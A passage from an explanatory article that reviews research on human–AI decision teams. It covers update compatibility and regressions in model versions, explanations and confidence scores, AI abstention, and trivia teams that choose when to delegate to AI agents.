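To see how compatible ordinary updates are, Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, without the new penalty. The classifiers predicted whether a convicted person would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. The researchers used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network.

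They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For the mortality task, this is the chance that the classifier predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Type of classifier | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
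| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital mortality | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital mortality | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the AUC but also introduced many new errors. In the worst case, the new logistic regression model for mortality was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

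That figure implies so many new errors that the new version can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right for no more than 62.5% of patients. Yet in the mortality data that Bansal and colleagues used in a later paper, only 13% of the patients died, so a classifier that predicted survival for everyone would be right 87% of the time. Either the old version was very inaccurate, or the new one ranked patients better but misclassified more of them. Neither case resembles a hospital replacing a 95%-accurate classifier with a 98%-accurate one, where the score cannot fall below 0.98.

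The researchers then trained the new logistic regression models with the penalty and gradually raised λ. At first, compatibility improved with hardly any loss of AUC, but each further gain reduced AUC by more. A developer can therefore improve compatibility by raising λ and stop when AUC starts to fall steeply.

Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a training method meant to reduce new errors in image classifiers. The method preserves the margin by which the right answer scores higher than the others, because a small change to the model can reverse a narrow lead.

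### New errors in language model updates

Updated language models also get some questions wrong that their older versions got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models across five updates, including updates to Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It reports the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score.

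On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this share was between 25% and 29%. It ranged from 3% to 24% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 5% to 55% on MATH, a harder set. Average accuracy rose in all but one of these 15 comparisons. For example, Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Qwen 3 got 365 of those wrong, but it correctly answered a slightly larger number that Qwen 2.5 had got wrong, so its accuracy was two percentage points higher.

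Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and Qwen 2.5 got fewer than half of them right. On GSM8K, where it was right about nine times in ten, only 2.6% of its right answers became wrong after the update.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked models each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times to separate lasting changes from luck. Llama 3.1's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than Llama 3's. It was reliably better on 321 questions and reliably worse on 270, more in each direction than chance would explain. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, so a physics student who switched because of the higher average would have got a worse tutor. Qwen 3 also improved overall but got worse at law, although chance could explain the number of questions on which it declined.

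These models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over. But an average can hide losses whatever the model's size.

### Whether people notice an update

An incompatible update does less harm if people know about it and start checking the AI's answers again, but a system can change without announcement. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked the daily answers of several chatbots. Mistral's answers changed when its chat interface changed mid-month. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5. These were judgements on political questions, so the changes don't show that either system became more or less accurate.

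In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people notice when the model changes. Participants used face recognition software to look for other photographs of a person in a historical picture. Over eight searches, the software switched at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021, and nobody told the participants which they were using. The researchers report that people had difficulty noticing the updates and formed conflicting theories about how the models behaved.

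Wang and Yin (2023) found in *Watch Out for Updates* that changes in the AI's explanations, which might alert people to an update, didn't affect how readily people adopted its recommendations. The changes could, however, affect how much people said they trusted the AI.

Even people who see the outcome of every decision may be slow to revise their beliefs about an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, re-analysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, they left the rating unchanged. This may often have been reasonable, since the AI had done what they expected, and some people may have changed their minds too little to enter a new number. The AI was not updated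 during the experiment, so the results give only an indirect reason to expect that people would relearn slowly after an update.

### The most accurate AI and the best teammate

The retraining penalty protects what people have learned about an old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, go further and argue that even a first version shouldn't always be as accurate as possible. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

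1. The person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone.
2. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *b* points, where *b* is at least 1.
3. Solving a case alone costs *k* points in time and effort.
4. The person has the same probability, *a*, of solving any case correctly.
5. The person acts rationally and treats the AI's stated confidence as the true probability that it is right.

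If the AI's confidence is *p*, accepting earns *p* − *b*(1 − *p*) points on average, and solving earns *a* − *b*(1 − *a*) − *k*. The person should therefore accept when *p* is at least *a* − *k*/(1 + *b*). In the main experiments, the person is always right (*a* = 1), a mistake loses 1 point (*b* = 1) and solving deducts half a point (*k* = 0.5), so the person accepts when the AI's confidence is 75% or more. Below that level, the person ignores the AI, so whether it is right makes no difference to the team.

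For example, suppose two classifiers label the same 100 cases. Each classifier has either high confidence (over 95%) or low confidence (70% or less) in each answer, and its confidence matches its accuracy.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure and right | 49 | 67 |
| Sure and wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Unsure and right | 35 | 15 |
| Unsure and wrong | 15 | 15 |
| **AI's accuracy** | **84%** | **82%** |
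| Points from accepting | 48 | 64 |
| Points from solving | 25 | 15 |
| **Team's points** | **73** | **79** |

Classifier B is less accurate than A, but the team scores higher with it because the person has to solve only 30 cases instead of 50. The gain comes entirely from saved effort, since the team makes three mistakes with B and only one with A. If the team lost 9 points per mistake instead of 1, it would score 65 with A and 55 with B.

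Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximise the team's points instead of their own accuracy. They measured both *empirical utility*, the average number of points from the actual decisions, and *expected utility*, which weights the points by confidence. Under expected utility, accepting a right recommendation made with 80% confidence earns 0.6 points instead of 1, and accepting a wrong one loses 0.6. These are the results for linear classifiers on real data, with simulated people.

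| Data | Change in AI's accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk (FICO) | −24.7 points | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German) | −1.5 points | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Recidivism | −17.0 points | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital mortality | −0.4 points | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

Expected utility rose by between 0 and 0.066, but empirical utility fell every time. On FICO, the new classifier learned to be unsure about every case, which left the simulated person to solve them all alone for 0.5 points each. The original classifier had raised the points from actual decisions above that level, and retraining removed the gain.

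The researchers treat the mismatch between the two measures as an open problem. They also found larger gains in expected utility when the simulated person was less accurate. On the mortality data, the gain was 0.127 for a person who was right 80% of the time. Still, the experiments give little evidence that real teams would make better decisions with such an AI. The fifth assumption also lets the simulated person know how far to trust each recommendation, which real people may not be able to do.

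### What compatibility costs as AI improves

The downside of giving up accuracy for the sake of the team may grow as AI improves. People have to relearn an AI's errors only once per update, but a less accurate AI makes extra errors for as long as they use it.

Suppose the doctor used to catch 80% of the old classifier's errors, so the team made 10 mistakes per 1,000 patients. With the 98%-accurate classifier, the team makes 20 per 1,000 until the doctor learns the new pattern of errors. If the doctor then catches 80% of them, the team makes only 4. If relearning takes 1,000 patients, the team makes up for the extra mistakes over the next 1,700 or so. If the new classifier were 99.5% accurate, it would make only 5 errors per 1,000, and the team would improve at once even if the doctor never caught any of them. Holding back an AI that accurate to preserve the doctor's old habits would be a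 mistake.

But the calculation for the 98% classifier assumes that the doctor has time to relearn. If the hospital installs another incompatible version every 1,000 patients, the team makes 20 mistakes each time and never gets down to 4. The trade-off curves also show that developers can often reduce new errors by making an update somewhat more compatible, with very little loss of accuracy.

Another option is to release the more accurate AI and guard against the new errors it might make. Sheng and Lu tried this by sending the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk of a new error back to the old language model. In three tests, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points, because the old model also got wrong some questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

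The same approach worked better in a simulated hospital update. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used records of 78,475 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They compared a model updated to use laboratory results with one retrained on only the old kinds of data. Each model put the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list.

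The model with laboratory results caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients who had no results yet, it caught 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. The update had no new measurements for these patients, and tested patients whose scores had risen took their places on the list. A clinician who had come to rely on the list to find sick patients before their tests would have had no warning of the change.

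Siddappa and colleagues then set separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results, so that untested patients kept roughly the share of alerts that the retrained model gave them. This restored most or all of their catch rate and barely worsened the overall result. The separate thresholds were possible because a hospital can see which patients have no laboratory results. Sheng and Lu had no such label for the questions at risk, and no single warning sign they tested worked best across all tasks and updates.

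## Explanations and confidence scores when person and AI are equally accurate

The players in CAJA had no opinion of their own about whether a box was defective. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied tasks that people can do without an AI. They also tested two kinds of help that CAJA lacked, a confidence score and an explanation for each recommendation.

Many earlier studies found that explanations make teams more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that far ahead, anything that persuades people to accept more of its recommendations makes the team more accurate, even if people can't tell which recommendations are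 right.

### An AI no better than its users

To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two of the three tasks, participants decided whether a beer review or a book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. In pilot tests, people working alone correctly judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews, and correctly answered 67% of LSAT questions. The final experiment used 50 reviews of each kind, of which the AI got 84% right, and 20 LSAT questions, of which it got 65% right.

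One group worked without the AI. All the others saw its recommendation and its confidence score, and most of them also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- reasons for the recommended answer only
- reasons for each of the AI's two most likely answers
- an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold.

For the reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. One group instead saw phrases that a researcher had picked as the most convincing. The researchers found no software that could explain answers to LSAT questions, so one of them wrote a sentence or two in support of each answer.

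Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants saw the right answer after every case, so they could learn how far to trust the explanations. They earned 5 cents for each review they got right and a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so accepting all its recommendations would not earn the bonus.

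### Teams that beat both of their members

Every kind of team was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores were right 89% of the time. The same help raised accuracy by a fifth on the LSAT questions but by only about 2% on the book reviews, because there were few book reviews that people found hard and the AI got right.

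The confidence scores could account for the whole gain on the beer reviews. The AI made one mistake on the 25 reviews it was most confident about and seven on the other 25. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answers on the first 25 and judges the rest alone, with their usual accuracy of 82%. They would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews right, or 89%, which is what the teams scored.

It's less clear that participants worked this way. Only 22% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using the confidence scores. Every team saw the scores, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done with the recommendations alone.

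### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

None of the explanations significantly improved people's accuracy over the confidence score alone on any task. On the beer reviews, people who also saw reasons for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw only the score.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The loss has to be much larger than the gain to cancel it, because the AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about only eight. If explanations raise acceptance of right recommendations by 2 percentage points, they have to raise acceptance of wrong ones by 10.5 points to leave accuracy unchanged. A difference that large is quite possible when people already accept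 nearly all of the right recommendations.

On the book reviews, however, the same explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves and learned to rely on it less.

The adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the AI when it was unsure, but they didn't make the teams more accurate. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer. The hand-picked phrases were no more effective, but they were popular. On beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

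Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, report a similar pattern with explanations written by a language model. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

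Explanations did make these participants more accurate overall, by about 3 percentage points. As in the older studies, this was because three-quarters of the recommendations were right, so people gained by accepting more of them (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9). Even the most accurate group was right only 67% of the time and would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

### Why a convincing explanation may not help

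An explanation helps a person recognise wrong answers only if it tends to look worse when the answer is wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers. How much a person can learn from the explanation then depends on how often the AI gives a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Chance the AI is right if the explanation is convincing | Chance the AI is right if it is unconvincing |
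| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |

In the top row, the explanation carries no information, so it is a mistake to become more willing to accept the AI's answer because of it. In the bottom row, a person who would be right half the time working alone should override the AI whenever its explanation is unconvincing.

Common methods of explanation tend towards the top row because they look for whatever supports the AI's answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a film review that the AI wrongly labels as positive:

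1. The software highlights the words that most influenced the AI, which are the reviewer's praise for the special effects.
2. The reader looks at the highlighted words and sees that the reviewer did praise the special effects.
3. The reader accepts the label, having found a true reason for it.
4. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, and nothing in the highlighted words reveals this.

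Even if the explanation describes perfectly how the AI reached its answer, the reader still needs to know whether other parts of the review outweigh the praise. The only way to find out is to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

An AI can also give a correct answer with a bad explanation. A reader who notices that the explanation is bad may reject the answer. Even a reader who avoids this mistake has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

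People can also rely on a cue that carries no information. Some of Mishra and colleagues' participants saw two extra verdicts on each car, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. Participants who saw the verdicts still accepted more recommendations, both right and wrong, when the two agreed. The mistake was easy to make because agreement between two sources is often a good sign outside the laboratory.

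### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce complementarity only to the extent that they help a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

Computer science has many problems like this, where a solution may take very long to find but is quick to check. The check often shows only whether the proposed solution is right, not whether another exists. If the AI's path crosses a wall, the person knows that this path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way through.

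The style of the explanation matters less than the task. Highlighted text was little use for the film review, but it works well when the task is finding where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia giving that as his birthplace, the reader can accept the answer without reading the rest of the article.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 teams did, and those three also did better than either member alone when no explanations were given. Two of the three come from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known.

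*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested how effort affects over-reliance. When the researchers made the task harder, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations alone. Over-reliance rose again when they made the explanations harder to understand, and fell when they paid a bonus for good performance. People seem to check an explanation when doing so takes less effort than solving the problem and the result matters enough to them. Over-reliance is therefore partly a choice about where to put effort, and designers can influence that choice.

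For many important predictions, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, no explanation can provide a cheap check.

### Estimating who is likelier to be right

A person who can't check the answer has to go with whoever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. Fok and Weld think researchers should judge people's reliance on AI by how good this choice was given those odds, rather than by whether the answer turned out to be right. Someone who is right 60% of the time and follows an AI that is almost never wrong has made a good decision, even if the AI is wrong that time.

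To decide whether to follow the AI, a person needs to compare its chance of being right with their own, and a confidence score gives only the AI's. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore tried to estimate the person's chance of being right about each case. They couldn't just ask people, because in a small preliminary study people's confidence in their answers was unrelated to their accuracy.

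Participants had to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. Ma and colleagues estimated each participant's chance of being right as follows:

1. The participant judges 20 people without help.
2. Software infers rules that would reproduce these judgements, such as "if the person is over 40 and has a degree, answer 'more'".
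3. The participant corrects any rules that don't match how they think.
4. For each new case, the software finds the ten most similar people whose incomes it knows, and applies the participant's rules to them.
5. The share of these ten that the rules get right, adjusted for similarity, becomes the estimate.

The adjustment pulls the estimate towards 50% when the ten people aren't very similar to the new case:

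estimate = average of [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5], with *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*).

Here *c* is 1 if the rules give the right answer for one of the ten and 0 if they don't, and *d* is that person's distance from the new case. Suppose all ten are at distance 2, so *w* is 0.5, and the rules are right about eight of them. Each right answer then counts as 0.75 and each wrong one as 0.25, which makes the estimate 65%. By this estimate, the participant is more likely to be right than the AI if the AI's confidence is 60%, but less likely if it is 80%.

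In a test with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at the cases in which either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Their method identified which one was right in 76% of these cases, compared with 67% for the usual method of relying on the AI whenever its confidence is above a fixed threshold.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants, who made 20 more predictions. The AI was right about 70% of these cases. Three groups used interfaces based on the new estimates. One interface showed, side by side, the person's and the AI's chances of being right. Another asked for the person's own answer first if the person was more likely to be right, and otherwise started with the AI's recommendation. The third showed only an explanation, without the recommendation, when the person was more likely to be right.

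| What participants saw | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Recommendation and AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Both chances side by side | 75.8% |
| Own answer first when the person is likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden when the person is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Unlike the confidence score alone, the new interfaces all produced complementarity. The improvement came mainly from people following the AI less often when it was wrong. But it was less than one extra right answer per person over 20 cases, and only the interface that sometimes asked for the person's answer first was significantly better than the confidence score.

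That interface may also have worked simply because people who have to answer before they see a recommendation are likely to think harder about the case, whoever is the better judge. A group that answered first on randomly chosen cases would have separated this effect from the benefit of the estimates. The side-by-side display didn't change whether people answered before seeing the recommendation, but a quarter of those who used it said they ignored the numbers, and some doubted that software could estimate how good they were at the task.

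The confidence score was also less useful here than in the experiment with beer reviews. Ma and colleagues' AI was right 80% of the time when it was confident and 60% when it wasn't, compared with 96% and 72% for the beer reviews. Their participants also didn't find out the right answers during the task. The method works only if software can infer from 20 examples the rules a person uses to judge cases. It would be much harder to apply to a doctor reading a scan.

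### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice require participants to answer. In real life, people can also admit that they don't know, which is often the best choice when neither they nor the AI is reliable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit not knowing when they can ask an AI.

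Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In all but the first experiment, participants saw wrong answers that the model had produced earlier.

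In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. With no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with it got 9.2% right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

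Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. The results below are from the fourth experiment, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question.

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average result per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
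| With AI | 16% | 8% | 76% | −6 cents |

The payments helped a little. Without them, the AI group had declined 2% of questions and got 11% right. People also asked the AI for help less often when money was at stake, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they would have done much better by declining every question. In a final experiment, the AI's answers appeared automatically, and people still declined only 1% of the time without payments and 7% with them.

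Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. The payments made it worth answering whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and people with access to the AI were about 74% confident on average when money was at stake. If they meant that figure literally, answering was a reasonable bet, and their mistake was to believe the AI. By Fok and Weld's standard, the question is whether they had good reason to believe it.

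The experiments therefore show how badly people can do when they have no warning that the AI can't answer a question, but not how often this happens with better systems. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got most of the same questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one. Nobody has yet tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right, though not declining would then often be sensible.

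### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI could also *abstain*, withholding its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Developers have worked on abstention for years, but it helps only if people still listen when the AI does give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debt.

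For each decision, participants first chose an option, then saw the AI's response and could change their choice. Two of the options were good and the rest were clearly worse. Whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended a good option. One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the experiment. Participants did not learn whether their choices were good.

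The last two decisions, on which both groups received advice, measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made the self-rated experts more willing to take advice. Everyone else became less willing, but the decrease was small enough to be due to chance. People's actual accuracy on their first choices didn't predict how they responded to abstention, so their response depended on how good they thought they were.

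Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept advice. Among those whose first choice was bad, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first abstained. Later, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always received advice and rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, in the group where the AI sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the fall in the first group was not quite statistically significant.

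Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. People who trust their own judgement have to reconcile it with each new recommendation from the AI, and occasional breaks may keep them willing to consider its advice. The self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

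Some of it may come from the comparison group. On two decisions, the AI recommended that participants in that group switch to the other good option even if they had already chosen a good one. A confident person might well find such advice annoying. The researchers found no sign that people who had faced more disagreement from the AI accepted less advice later, but there were only 115 self-rated experts across both groups.

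Because the AI's advice was always sound, the experiment measures people's willingness to take advice, not their ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI also abstained at random, so people could not infer from an abstention that it was likely to err on that case. If it abstained only on cases it often gets wrong, people would have fewer bad recommendations to catch, and they would know to think a case through for themselves when they saw "No advice available."

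## Trivia teams that choose when to let an AI answer

In the personal finance experiment, the software withheld advice at random. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which the players themselves could silence an AI teammate. They could let the AI answer before anyone had seen its answer, which is called *delegation*. They also decided whether to accept an answer already on the screen, which the researchers call *adoption*.

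Nine teams with a total of 23 experienced players competed in 24 matches. Before playing, each team picked two AI agents as teammates. Entrants in an open competition had built the 16 agents from language models. Some agents used a single model, while others passed each question through as many as four. Their accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and had to work out from play which ones were good.

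The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI. People tend to struggle with exact facts and links between distant subjects, while language models tend to struggle with indirect references and cultural knowledge. Of the bonus questions, 45% were clearly harder for people and 11% were clearly harder for the AI.

### Muting an AI before it answers

Each round opens with a *tossup*, a question that a moderator reads aloud, with clues that go from obscure to easy. Anyone on either team, including the AI agents, can buzz in and answer at any point. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one usually loses 5. A wrong answer also shuts the whole team out of the question, so a player who buzzes too early can stop a teammate who would have got it right from answering.

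In one match, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI agent buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. A muted agent can't buzz for the rest of the match, but it still advises on the bonus questions.

Muting an agent pays only if the team does better without it. If an agent is right with probability *p* when it buzzes, each buzz earns on average

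10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 points,

which is positive whenever the agent is right more than a third of the time. The agents' buzzes were right 70.6% of the time, so the average one earned about 5.6 points. The players' own buzzes were right 80% of the time and earned about 7. A strong team that would nearly always get to answer the question itself should therefore mute an average agent, and a weak team that often stays silent should leave it on. To decide well, players have to judge themselves as well as the AI.

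Gor and colleagues estimated how many tossup points each team would have had if it had muted its agents at other times or not at all. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting. They captured 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of every question and every buzz. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and missed points that its agents would have won.

The timing looks much worse, with only 9% of mutings coming at the best moment, 73% late and 18% early. But a team can hardly mute an agent for a mistake it hasn't made yet, so even sensible players will usually be later than the oracle. The early mutings were bigger misjudgements. They came 9.8 questions too soon on average, in games of 20 tossups, apparently because teams gave up after a bad start on agents that would have earned points later.

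These results rest on less data than the paper's count of 387 delegation decisions suggests, because that figure is the number of tossup answers, and teams muted an agent only about 150 times. The researchers also couldn't know what a player would have answered if an agent hadn't already buzzed in wrongly. They compared the teams with a policy of never muting, but not with one of muting both agents from the start. If most of the agents were too hasty to be useful, muting both might have produced much of the gain without any judgement.

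### Accepting or rejecting an answer on the screen

The team that wins a tossup gets a bonus question in three parts. Each part is an AI-advised decision with two advisers:

1. The players agree on a first answer without help.
2. They see an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two agents.
3. They keep their answer, adopt an agent's or give a new one.

For example, one question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players answered nitrogen, which is right. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The players kept their answer.

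| Who answers | Right |
| --- | --- |
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Somebody who always picks the right agent, if there is one | 77.6% |
| Oracle ceiling (players or either agent right) | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams achieved complementarity by a wide margin and finished slightly above the oracle ceiling. They could exceed the ceiling because discussion sometimes produced an answer that nobody had given at first. When the players and both agents all started out wrong, the team still got the question right 5.5% of the time.

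Much of the gain came from cases that needed little judgement. About half the time, the players had no initial answer or weren't confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an agent's answer 96% of the time.

Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of 666 cases, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of 998. Both rates make the teams look better than they were. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one agent agreed with the players' right answer, so the teams had little reason to abandon it. In the other 62, they gave it up 12.9% of the time. The 998 cases are harder to interpret because, together with the 666, they exceed the 1,440 adoption decisions the researchers count in total. They also seem to include wrong answers that neither agent could have corrected. Elsewhere the researchers say that teams adopted a right AI answer 94.4%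 of the time, which would mean they missed 5.6%.

Overconfidence caused most of the roughly 39 misses. In about 30 of them, the players were confident of their wrong first answer. In 31 cases, one agent gave the same wrong answer as the players while the other gave the right one. The players rejected the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, which accounted for about 20 of the misses. The researchers attribute these rejections to confirmation bias.

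That seems harsh. The same data contain at least 183 cases in which the players had the right answer, one agent agreed with it and the other disagreed. Players who always sided with the agreeing agent would have been right in those 183 cases and wrong in the 31. The habit was sensible, and the 64.5% covers only the cases where following it gave the wrong answer.

The agents' confidence scores apparently helped little when the agents disagreed. One of the researchers, who had tournament experience, watched the recordings and noted what teams relied on when they changed their answer. The table gives approximate counts for cases where there was no agreed AI answer to follow and at least one of the available answers was right.

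| What the team went by | Decisions | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own knowledge | 231 | 91% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| An agent's confidence score | 11 | 55% |

The 55% means six right answers out of 11, and 11 answers are too few to show that the scores were worthless. There is still good reason to distrust the scores, because different people built the agents, so 93% from one and 87% from another aren't on the same scale.

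The result for the players' own knowledge is based on far more decisions. The main advantage of adoption over delegation is that people can often recognise an answer they can't recall. A player deciding whether to mute an agent has little information beyond its record, but a player who sees "nitrogen" on the screen can check it by counting along the periodic table.

Teams also improved with practice, as the players of the box-sorting game did. Their errors on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Practice may not explain all of this improvement, since each round had its own theme and the weaker teams dropped out before the final rounds. Teams also chose new agents as they went along, so by the end they may have had better agents as well as a better sense of when to believe them.

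The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. Even so, the players had the right answer when both agents were wrong in only 3.6% of cases. Stronger agents would probably shrink that share, making it harder for a team to do better than its AI.

### When people delegate and when the AI does

People without the trivia players' experience were much worse at delegating in an earlier set of experiments. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to identify what was in 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels each time (*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*). One group worked alone. Another group knew an image classifier's overall accuracy and could hand it any photograph, but couldn't see its answer.

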